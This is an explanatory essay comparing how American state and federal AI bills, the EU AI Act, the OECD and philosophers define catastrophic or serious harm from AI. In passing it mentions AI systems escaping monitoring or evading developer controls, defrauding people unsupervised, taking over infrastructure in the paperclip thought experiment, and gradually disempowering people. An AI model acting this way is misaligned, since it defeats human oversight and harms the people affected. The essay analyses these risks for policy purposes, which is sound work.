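California's first attempt, SB 1047, set no minimum number of victims. It covered "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage, and explicitly included harm from a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, so a court would eventually have had to decide how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules with a better empirical basis and convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025.

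SB 53 was meant to carry out that report's recommendations, and its definition changed over the summer of 2025. On 16 July, the threshold was more than 100 people and the harm had to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By the time of the committee's second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the threshold was 50 and the harm had to come from a single incident.

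Although the lower number widened the definition, removing "scheme, or course of conduct" narrowed it. Suppose a model, acting without supervision, defrauded a million people of $2,000 each. Under the July text, the $2 billion loss would clearly have counted as the result of a scheme. Under the enacted law, someone would have to argue that the million thefts were a single incident. The law also covers fewer behaviours. The July text included a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, but the final text covers cyberattacks only where no human meaningfully oversees the model, which excludes attacks by a human hacker who uses it as a skilled assistant.

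The September analysis lists the narrowing of various definitions among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Halving the number of victims in the definition of catastrophe was one of the few changes that made the bill stricter.

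The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 similarly concerned "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature's leaders had agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with frontier AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, puts the thresholds in American bills at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage.

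A different Illinois bill used nearly the same numbers for the opposite purpose. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing SB 3444, which would shield frontier developers from liability when they kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer could then be worse off in court after seriously injuring 99 people than after seriously injuring 100. The legal effect of a definition of catastrophe depends on the law that uses it, and this bill would have reduced a company's responsibility for the kind of harm where California's law adds to it.

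The FRONTIER bill, which a member of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, keeps California's numbers and its single-incident requirement but changes the list. Assistance with a weapon no longer has to be "expert-level", as long as it is not publicly available, and the bill adds "cyber weapon" to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That closes at least part of the gap for human hackers. An official could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power and money, but could not change the numbers of victims and dollars in the definition of catastrophic risk.

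On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The main provision, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's controls.

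| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What depends on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | "mass casualties" | at least $500 million | whether a developer may release a model |
| SB 53, California, July 2025 version | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | which risks a developer must assess and publish plans for |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed in 2025 | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | whether a developer may deploy a model |
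| SB 53, as enacted | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | which risks a developer must assess and publish plans for |
| SB 3444, Illinois (2026 bill) | 100 or more | more than $1 billion | whether a developer escapes liability |
| FRONTIER bill (July 2026) | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | reporting, outside assessment and emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | whether a court can block a model |

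The Senate may produce another version. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on an unreleased bipartisan draft in September. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic later put a deal between Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar on hold.

### The case for the single-incident rule

Supporters have mostly defended these laws as a whole, so readers have to infer a case for the single-incident rule from what supporters say about the other provisions.

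Part of the case for defining catastrophe as a single event is that developers need to know what they must do. Before releasing a model, a company can test whether it gives useful help with a pathogen or tries to escape monitoring, but no company could list every way a billion conversations might go wrong. California's legislature wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and a short list of large events makes that more achievable. Leaving "incident" undefined makes the definition somewhat less clear, but perhaps less so than one would expect, because a company preparing for a biological attack doesn't need to know whether a court would count 400 hospital break-ins as one incident or many.

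A single event is also easier to trace to its cause than scattered deaths are. It leaves a scene, computer logs and usually some suspects, so investigators can work out what the model contributed. If System A's billion users died at the world's average rate, between 7 and 8 million of them would die every year anyway, and chance alone would move that total up or down by nearly 3,000 in a typical year. Even a perfect count would not reveal an extra 1,000 deaths. Investigators would have to find them by reading conversations and following up what happened to the users. This difficulty is a good reason not to make a developer's duties wait for proof of scattered deaths, but a weaker reason to leave such deaths out of the risks that developers must look for, since the developer holds the conversations and can search them more easily than anyone else.

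Supporters also want to keep the burden narrow. The Californian findings mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it approved of the focus on large companies and noted that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did. Its proposal for federal rules, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would likewise cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from developers with over $500 million in AI-related revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. But these size tests already protect small companies, so the single-incident rule instead relieves large ones, which would otherwise have to treat a much wider range of harm as catastrophic.

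The argument from emergency capacity fits the idea of concentration best. Sixty people with severe burns could overwhelm a region's hospitals if they all arrived on one night, but not if they arrived over a year. The July version of SB 53 would have required developers to send incident reports to the Attorney General, who enforces the law. The final version requires them to send the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which makes sense if the purpose is to start an emergency response. However, the argument does not support the rule's exact wording, because the law requires a common origin, and patients who arrive at the same time can overwhelm hospitals whatever made them ill.

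Supporters can add that other laws cover everyday harm. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER bill would leave generally applicable laws in place, along with state rules on how people deploy and use AI and laws that protect minors. The families of System A's victims could still sue for negligence, but to win, each family would have to show that the advice caused the death. That is hard to show because the deaths are so scattered, which is also why the frontier laws don't cover them. Leaving everyday harm to other laws works well when the harm is small and traceable, but neither kind of law deals well with System A's harm, which is large and nearly untraceable.

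### Do the numbers set an acceptable body count?

The figure of 50 attracted little public attention until the Anthropic draft appeared in October 2026. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) objected to it in the headline. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarked that killing 49 people and causing $999 million in damage apparently wasn't really a problem. Critics cited in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) accused technology companies of dictating acceptable body counts. A petition, Civic Shout's *Tell Congress*, made the case more carefully. It conceded that the number refers to predicted harm, so nobody would have to die before the government could act, but objected that officials might be unable to stop a serious threat if they expected fewer deaths than that. It added that nobody lets drug companies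 decide how many patients must be harmed before regulators can withdraw a drug.

The obvious reply is that setting a threshold for a legal consequence does not mean approving of harm below it. A law that reserves its longest sentences for thefts above a certain sum does not permit smaller thefts. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, makes this point about the power to block a release, though he also warns that companies tend to set requirements they can meet. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, gave a similar answer, quoted in full in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the threshold came directly from California law, that it neither absolved companies of liability nor restricted the government's other tools, and that it was probably time to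 re-evaluate it.

The reply that the number only determines which duties apply is convincing for SB 53, where it decides which risks a company must assess and write about and doesn't change whether a model that might kill 40 people is legal. The reply is incomplete for Anthropic's draft, where the same number decides whether the government can stop a model. Other federal departments could not suspend the model under the draft, and Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending one on catastrophic-risk grounds. If officials expected 40 deaths, they might have to rely on powers written for other purposes, or on lawsuits after the deaths.

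Yet the FRONTIER bill, which Hashim considers much stronger, uses the same threshold of 50 for its emergency orders, which would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Critics who focused on the threshold were therefore attacking a part of Anthropic's draft that also appears in the bill many of them preferred. The important differences are procedural. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and defend it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to persuade a federal judge, who would owe no deference to it or to the independent evaluators and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public.

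For some dangers, the exact threshold would hardly matter. An evaluator who concludes that a model could help someone release a dangerous pathogen cannot predict whether the release would kill 40 people or 60, and the plausible range probably extends into the thousands. The threshold matters more for cyberattacks, where an attack on one hospital might foreseeably kill five people and cost far less than $1 billion.

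Cimino defended the draft's court procedure by comparing it with emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. The comparison does not support the draft's threshold, because under the Occupational Safety and Health Act the Secretary of Labor can ask a court to stop a practice that could be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, even if it endangers only one worker. Mowshowitz objects to the analogy for a different reason. Frontier AI can go wrong in ways that nobody can undo, which he thinks calls for acting first and arguing in court later. He describes the thresholds as a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher, and he thinks the complaint that they are too high is valid.

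The list of behaviours would stop officials from blocking whichever model they disliked, even if the threshold were one person. A threshold that low would be unworkable if it applied to every kind of harm, because any system with a billion users will probably contribute to somebody's death. If the list stayed unchanged, the government still couldn't block System A over its medical advice, but it could act against a model that was about to shut down a hospital. Legislators who keep the list could therefore lower the threshold a long way before emergency orders could be used against ordinary chatbots.

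## Catastrophe as the accumulation of smaller harms

Several writers think AI could cause a catastrophe through smaller harms that add up or make one another worse, a danger usually called accumulative risk. They agree that the final loss must be enormous to count as a catastrophe, but they deny that it has to come from one event or one system. A law built around single incidents can overlook a society that declines for years without any such incident.

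### Decisive and accumulative paths

Kasirzadeh describes two causal paths to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive path, a single abrupt event, usually brought about by a superintelligent AI, causes the catastrophe. In the standard thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over computers, factories and power grids to make more, and nobody can stop it. On the accumulative path, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that wear down a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but accumulate.

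Her main scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI-made fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack infrastructure. People censor themselves because they know AI systems are watching them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

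Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI faults that hardly mattered in normal times now spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

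The scenario could support the hypothesis better. Kasirzadeh argues that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on three continents is not modest. It would almost certainly exceed California's threshold by itself, and it could be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. A trigger that countries cope with every year, such as a heatwave, would have been a better test. The scenario also still ends in a sudden event, and only the weakening beforehand is slow.

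The 2003 blackout in North America shows the mechanism on a smaller scale. On 14 August, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, a fairly ordinary fault. But a software failure had disabled the alarms in the control room, so the operators did not react in time, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Most of them had it back within about two days. The blackout is good evidence that an ordinary fault can bring down a weakened system, but not that the system then stays down, which is the part of the hypothesis that most needs support.

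### Vulnerability and slow collapse

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, explain in more general terms why an ordinary shock might be enough. They think researchers have concentrated too much on spectacular hazards, and they propose a formula:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society, such as buildings that collapse easily, and exposure is the contact between the two, such as having those buildings in an earthquake zone. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula is closer to a checklist than to an equation. But because it multiplies the three factors, the risk becomes about 3.4 times as large if each grows by half, whereas adding the three separate increases would make it only 2.5 times as large.

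Liu and colleagues draw on histories of collapsed civilisations to argue that minor shocks can tip a vulnerable society into decline. They quote the historian Niall Ferguson, who compares such a society to a sandcastle that collapses when one more grain lands on it. Many of the weaknesses they list are mundane, such as dependence on a few staple crops, and people knowingly accept some of them. For example, after the 2005 flood in New Orleans, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding a city that remains unsafe.

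In their examples, AI contributes to a catastrophe without being the source of the hazard. Unemployment from automation, frequent cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda might damage international cooperation so badly that governments could no longer deal with an engineered virus or climate change. California's definition would not cover this contribution, because the AI systems involved might have had nothing to do with the incident that killed people.

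### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to catastrophe that needs no trigger. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. That dependence means they cannot neglect human needs for long. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep enough of them alive and reasonably content. Economies also depend on human labour, and in the United States pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century.

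If AI does most of this work more cheaply, firms that keep human workers will lose to firms that don't, and countries will face similar pressure from their rivals. People would then lose the influence they had because they were needed. The paper compares such a country to an oil state that gets its income from exports and can give its citizens less attention.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Meanwhile, the companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them wealthier still. Problems in the economy, politics and culture would therefore make one another worse.

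People could gradually lose influence to AI without anyone being injured, so a count of injuries would miss most of the process. They might grow richer for decades as this happened, and only later find that AI-run businesses were outbidding them for land and energy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational.

Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe might also not cover accumulated harms, because it applies to one event at a time. If each of a hundred delegations reduced the remaining expected value of the future by 4%, less than 2% of the original value would be left, yet no single delegation would come near a 50% threshold. Greaves could count all hundred as one event, but only by stretching "event" to cover several decades.

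Chin groups both mechanisms under "gradual loss of control". Chin's definition describes small disruptions that weaken resilience until a critical event, as in Kasirzadeh's account, but the modelled pathway runs from automation to people who cannot afford to live. The two mechanisms are worth separating because they need different remedies. Spare generators would help in Kasirzadeh's blackout but would not help citizens their government no longer needed.

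### Addition and interaction

People who say that small harms accumulate may mean that the harms add up to a large one, or that they change society so that the total harm exceeds the sum of the individual harms. These two claims need different evidence.

A hundred services like System A would together kill about 100,000 people every year, as many as System B's event would kill in total. Repairing one service would save about 1,000 people a year, whatever happened to the others. Accumulated harm can be even larger than this, as with tobacco, which kills more than 7 million people a year without any single event. To support the addition claim for AI, researchers would need to estimate the harm from each system reliably and check that they had not counted the same victims twice. Many people who accept the arithmetic would still dispute whether the total should be called a "catastrophe".

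For interaction, imagine a city where accidents, fraud and breakdowns cause 10 units of damage a month and repair crews can fix up to 12. Unrepaired damage gets in the crews' way, so every 10 units of backlog reduce their capacity by 1. If b is the backlog and d is the new damage each month, then

next month's backlog = b + d − (12 − 0.1b)

except that the backlog cannot fall below zero. It grows whenever b is greater than 10 × (12 − d). With 10 units of new damage a month, the tipping point is therefore a backlog of 20. A storm that leaves a backlog of 15 is a nuisance, and the crews clear it in 15 months.

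Now suppose AI failures raise the monthly damage from 10 to 11. In a normal month the crews still repair everything, so nothing seems to change. But the tipping point for the backlog has fallen to 10, so after the same storm the backlog grows instead of shrinking, and within 33 months the crews can't repair anything. Neither the storm nor the AI failures would have caused lasting damage alone.

Annual totals of harm would not have revealed the danger in advance. Researchers would have to compare how quickly similar places recover from similar shocks. Slower recovery where AI failures were more common would support the interaction claim if other differences could not explain it, while equally fast recovery would count against it. Interactions can also make the total harm smaller than the sum of the separate harms. Somebody fooled by one fake video may distrust the next one, and two systems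 that endanger the same patient can cause at most one death between them.

Recent work has mostly described possible interactions rather than measured them. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes how an initial failure could spread through a food system that relied on AI for irrigation, pest control or logistics. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) starts from documented harms of automated decisions in welfare systems and imagines a future in which interacting AI agents produce an unofficial system of social scoring. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) has data on how chatbot users can lose some of their independent judgement, but it argues for a link between those conversations and gradual disempowerment rather than measuring it. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to support her hypothesis.

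### Systemic risk in EU law

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than the American laws to covering accumulated harm. Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market. That effect can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the models. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

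But the requirement about capabilities is a real limit. Capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a much weaker chatbot would give the same careless medical advice, the deaths System A causes are arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities, no matter how many people die.

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists six features that help make a risk systemic, none of which is essential.

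| Feature | System A | System B, if its event is a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capabilities | probably not, since better models should give better advice | yes |
| Grows with the model's reach | yes | not necessarily |
| Can strike faster than people can respond | no | yes |
| Can set off other risks or chain reactions | only if it damages something wider, such as trust in doctors | yes |
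| Hard or impossible to reverse | the deaths are, but the developer can correct the model | the deaths are, and perhaps some of the other damage |
| A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | no | yes |

The list allows for both ideas of catastrophe, but System B fits it better. The Code also names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the most likely to be diffuse, since a model could influence a large population through many separate conversations.

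Developers decide from their own analysis whether most other diffuse harms count as systemic risks under the Code. They must consider a wide range of them, including risks to mental health, privacy, democratic processes and economic security, as well as discrimination and the concentration of power. If a developer judges any of these risks systemic, it must apply the Code's later steps to that risk, such as estimating the probability and severity of harm. It may, however, use looser criteria for judging the risk acceptable when measurable levels of capability don't suit it. If the developer judges none of them systemic, the later steps apply only to the four named risks. Developers must take account of relevant information from the EU's AI Office, which gives officials some influence over these decisions.

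A developer could follow this procedure honestly and still miss an interaction. Suppose the city's extra unit of monthly damage comes from ten developers' models, each adding 0.1. Each developer, examining only its own model, would find that the tipping point falls from 20 to 19, so a storm that leaves a backlog of 15 would still seem harmless. All ten could report this correctly and the city would still tip. The Code lists interactions with other AI systems and the vulnerability of the affected environment as sources of risk, so a careful developer might notice. But the chairs who led the drafting expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, and one public body could add up their results more reliably. Kasirzadeh similarly proposes a network of oversight bodies that would monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking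 system.

### Thresholds, predictions and resistance

Critics object that the accumulative view has no clear threshold. It does lack a threshold for acting, which would establish how much weakening is too much. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for later work, and Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points among their open questions. The lack of a threshold hardly matters for the final outcome, because the view concerns how a catastrophe comes about and is compatible with any measure of its size, including Bostrom and Ćirković's 10 million deaths.

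*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests judging disempowerment by whether people can preserve or restore meaningful control over their affairs. It points out that neither severe harm nor a temporary loss of control proves that a loss is permanent. This criterion is sensible, but if people waited for proof that they could not recover, it would be too late to prevent the loss.

The objection that the view is unfalsifiable is harder to answer. Thirty years without a collapse would be compatible with it, since the harms might still be accumulating. Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that the model is too complex to be useful, and replies that the complexity is a reason for better monitoring. But monitoring tests a hypothesis only if its supporters say beforehand which results would count against it.

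Kulveit and colleagues partly do this by proposing measures. For the economy, they suggest AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI, and how much AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content humans create, and for politics, the complexity of legislation and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. Measures like these could test the idea that governments serve people because they need them. That idea would look much weaker if labour's share of income fell far below 60% and governments remained as responsive to voters as before. Norway offers a partial test today. It earns a great deal from oil and is still a healthy democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. However, Norwegians also pay high taxes, so their government still needs them.

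Some indicators would give false comfort. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation advances and then collapse before it is complete. A government that watched wages would see good news until quite late, just as the city's officials would see no backlog before the storm. Better indicators would measure how far institutions still depend on people and how much spare capacity they have for repairs. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) defines measurable indicators of how companies help society withstand risks from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These would show what companies contribute, but someone would still have to check whether recovery became faster.

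Some critics also complain that the view turns every harm into a potential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and the city example suggests how to tell which do. In that example, a harm matters only if it adds to the monthly damage or slows repairs. Nearly every harm takes up somebody's time, but the amounts differ greatly. A harm that added a thousandth of a unit each month would lower the tipping point by only a hundredth of a unit. The complaint is fair against anyone who calls a harm potentially catastrophic without giving a mechanism and at least a rough size.

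The most substantial criticism, made by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes things worse and depicts societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks this makes their scenarios unlikely to unfold as written. The criticism goes a little too far, since Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, regulation and protest, though mainly to explain why these might fail. For example, a state with AI-powered security forces could prevent unrest before it started.

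Much of this disagreement is about how quickly societies respond. In the city, one extra unit of repair capacity would reverse the growth of the backlog only if it arrived within seven months of the storm. Whether real societies respond in time probably varies a lot between harms, and neither side has estimates.

Jedlička suggests that the greatest disruption could come from people's expectations of advanced AI, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. A society weakened by years of small harms might then break down suddenly in a conflict over AI, long before it reached the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes.

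## Serious harm to individuals and to rights, without a catastrophe threshold

Writers who study accumulation care about small harms because they might lead to enormous loss. On another view, a harm can be serious even if it leads to nothing else, because what matters is what happened to the person. She may have died, gone bankrupt or lost a job because of her ethnicity, and her injury is equally serious however many others suffer the same one. A law based on this view doesn't need a catastrophe threshold, but it still has to define which harms are serious.

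### Claims that do not add up

T. M. Scanlon (1998) gives a well-known argument for this view in *What We Owe to Each Other*. He imagines that electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by taking the station off the air for fifteen minutes, during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

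Someone who adds up harms will find this hard to accept. If an hour of Jones's pain is ten million times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of football, an audience of eleven million is enough to make waiting the better choice. A higher estimate of his pain only raises the number of viewers required. Scanlon avoids the problem by comparing people one at a time. Under his theory, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Objections to a principle must come from individuals, so the viewers can't pool theirs, and no single viewer's objection is as strong as Jones's.

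Scanlon still thinks the number of people harmed matters when the harms are comparable. He thinks rescuers who can save either one person or five others from drowning should save the five. A government that accepted his theory could therefore send more help to a disaster with 100,000 deaths than to an accident with one. But it couldn't justify the one death by pointing to small benefits for a very large number of people.

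That restriction matters for System A, the hypothetical service whose advice kills about 1,000 of its billion users a year. Suppose it saves each user five minutes a week. That adds up to nearly 500,000 years of human time annually, while the deaths take away about 40,000 years if each victim would otherwise have lived another 40. The service looks excellent on totals alone, but Scanlon's method compares a death with a few saved hours, and the death clearly matters more.

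However, the comparison changes if one makes it before anyone knows who will die. Each user then gets more than four hours a year in exchange for a one-in-a-million risk of death, roughly the risk of driving a few hundred kilometres, and most people would accept that. Philosophers disagree about which comparison is right. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends the one made beforehand. Scanlon's book allows projects that will probably injure somebody, as long as the people running them take reasonable precautions. Whether the developer took such precautions seems the most useful test for a product like System A. If it could have prevented most of the bad advice cheaply but didn't, each victim has a strong complaint, and would have the same complaint if there were only three victims.

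Rights can play a similar role to Scanlon's individual objections. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called them "trumps", because a government can't override them merely by showing that the public would gain overall. Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever the benefits to others. But in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he left open whether people could violate rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". So someone who judges which harms are serious without a catastrophe threshold may still need one to decide when rights can be overridden. For example, they may need one to decide whether a government could read everybody's messages to find a person making an engineered virus.

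### Objections to putting catastrophe first

The political version of this view became prominent in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential critique of large language models in 2021, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers. They wanted regulators to deal with harm companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, and synthetic media that reproduces prejudice. They argued that talk of powerful future minds obscures the responsibility of the people and companies that build and deploy the systems.

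In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson observed that big AI companies were investing in research on advanced AI while cutting the teams that handled harm from existing products. They did not dismiss the dangers of advanced AI, but argued that technical work on controlling a model doesn't settle who should benefit from it or who should decide how people use it. Nelson had earlier led the White House office that wrote the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), whose protections, such as freedom from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative, apply regardless of how many people are harmed.

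Gebru and Bender doubt many of the catastrophe scenarios, whereas Lazar and Nelson object to letting those scenarios define the whole field. Lazar and Nelson's position is easier to defend, because it would hold even if there were good evidence that AI could kill millions of people. Such evidence would not change the complaint of the Dutch families discussed below.

### One death is enough under the EU AI Act

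The EU AI Act sets a much lower threshold for serious incidents than California sets for catastrophic risk. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it causes, even indirectly, any of four kinds of harm. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the word "any" means that one kind is sufficient and that the four are not ranked by severity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission would interpret each kind.

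The definition first lists a person's death or serious harm to their health. The draft guidance counts a hospital stay, a temporary impairment of a bodily function, and a psychological illness that prevents someone from carrying on with daily life as serious harm. One broken leg could qualify, whereas California's SB 53 requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

The next kind of harm is a disruption of critical infrastructure, which must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversibility include contamination of water and the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct. A blackout like the one in North America in 2003 would probably not meet this test, since most people had power again within two days. But if an AI failure had caused it, a single resulting death would make it a serious incident.

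The definition also covers infringements of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. This part omits the word "serious", so one unlawful rejection of a job applicant would seem to qualify. The European Commission reads it much more narrowly and would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

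The last kind is serious harm to property or the environment. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. On its own, this test would cover a washing machine damaged beyond use. According to a footnote in the guidance, assessments of seriousness should generally consider scale, scope and monetary value, which presumably excludes such cases. The threshold is still far below California's $1 billion.

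The Commission defines indirect harm broadly, which favors victims. An AI system contributes to a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the system's failure, even if a human made the final decision. In one of the guidance's examples, a system misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly labels somebody unreliable, and a lender refuses the loan. The rule applies only if the system was being used as intended or misused in a way its provider could reasonably foresee, so an unexpected mistake by a user doesn't count. The rule would probably cover patients who follow System A's advice instead of seeing a doctor, since any developer of a popular chatbot can foresee that.

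The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has widely criticized much of the definition as vague or undefined. The criticism is fair for the word "serious", which the draft guidance only partly clarifies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission had still not published the final guidance when the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

### When the EU's rules apply

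Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications, score credit or help decide who gets public benefits. The duty was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the definition and the reporting article unchanged, but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

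The reporting article already formally applies. But while the law was under negotiation, the Council of the EU explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so for now the article covers no systems. Systems already on the market generally come under the rules only after a significant change in design, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

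Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If System A ran on such a model, its developer might have to report even one death that it knew the advice had caused, though California's law would probably not cover any of the thousand deaths.

The 2026 amendments also contain a rule without a catastrophe threshold. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union describes non-consensual intimate images as sexual violence against individuals. A provider breaks the rule by releasing a system intended to generate such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produces it. The regulation mentions that the technology enables large-scale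 abuse, but the ban would apply to somebody who used it against one person.

### The OECD's ladder

The OECD paper by Perset and Aranda arranges AI harms from hazards to disasters. Its definition of a serious incident closely follows the EU's, except that a human rights violation counts only if it is serious. The paper adds a category of serious hazards, which could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

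| Category | What it requires | Whether scale matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | AI could plausibly lead to harm | no |
| Serious hazard | AI could plausibly lead to a serious incident or disaster | only if the possible outcome is a disaster |
| Incident | AI led to an injury, a disruption of infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | no, one injured person is enough |
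| Serious incident | AI led to a death or to a serious harm of one of the other kinds | not for a death, but several smaller incidents can together become serious |
| Disaster | a serious incident disrupted a community or society and may have tested or exceeded its ability to cope | yes, relative to the size and resources of the community |

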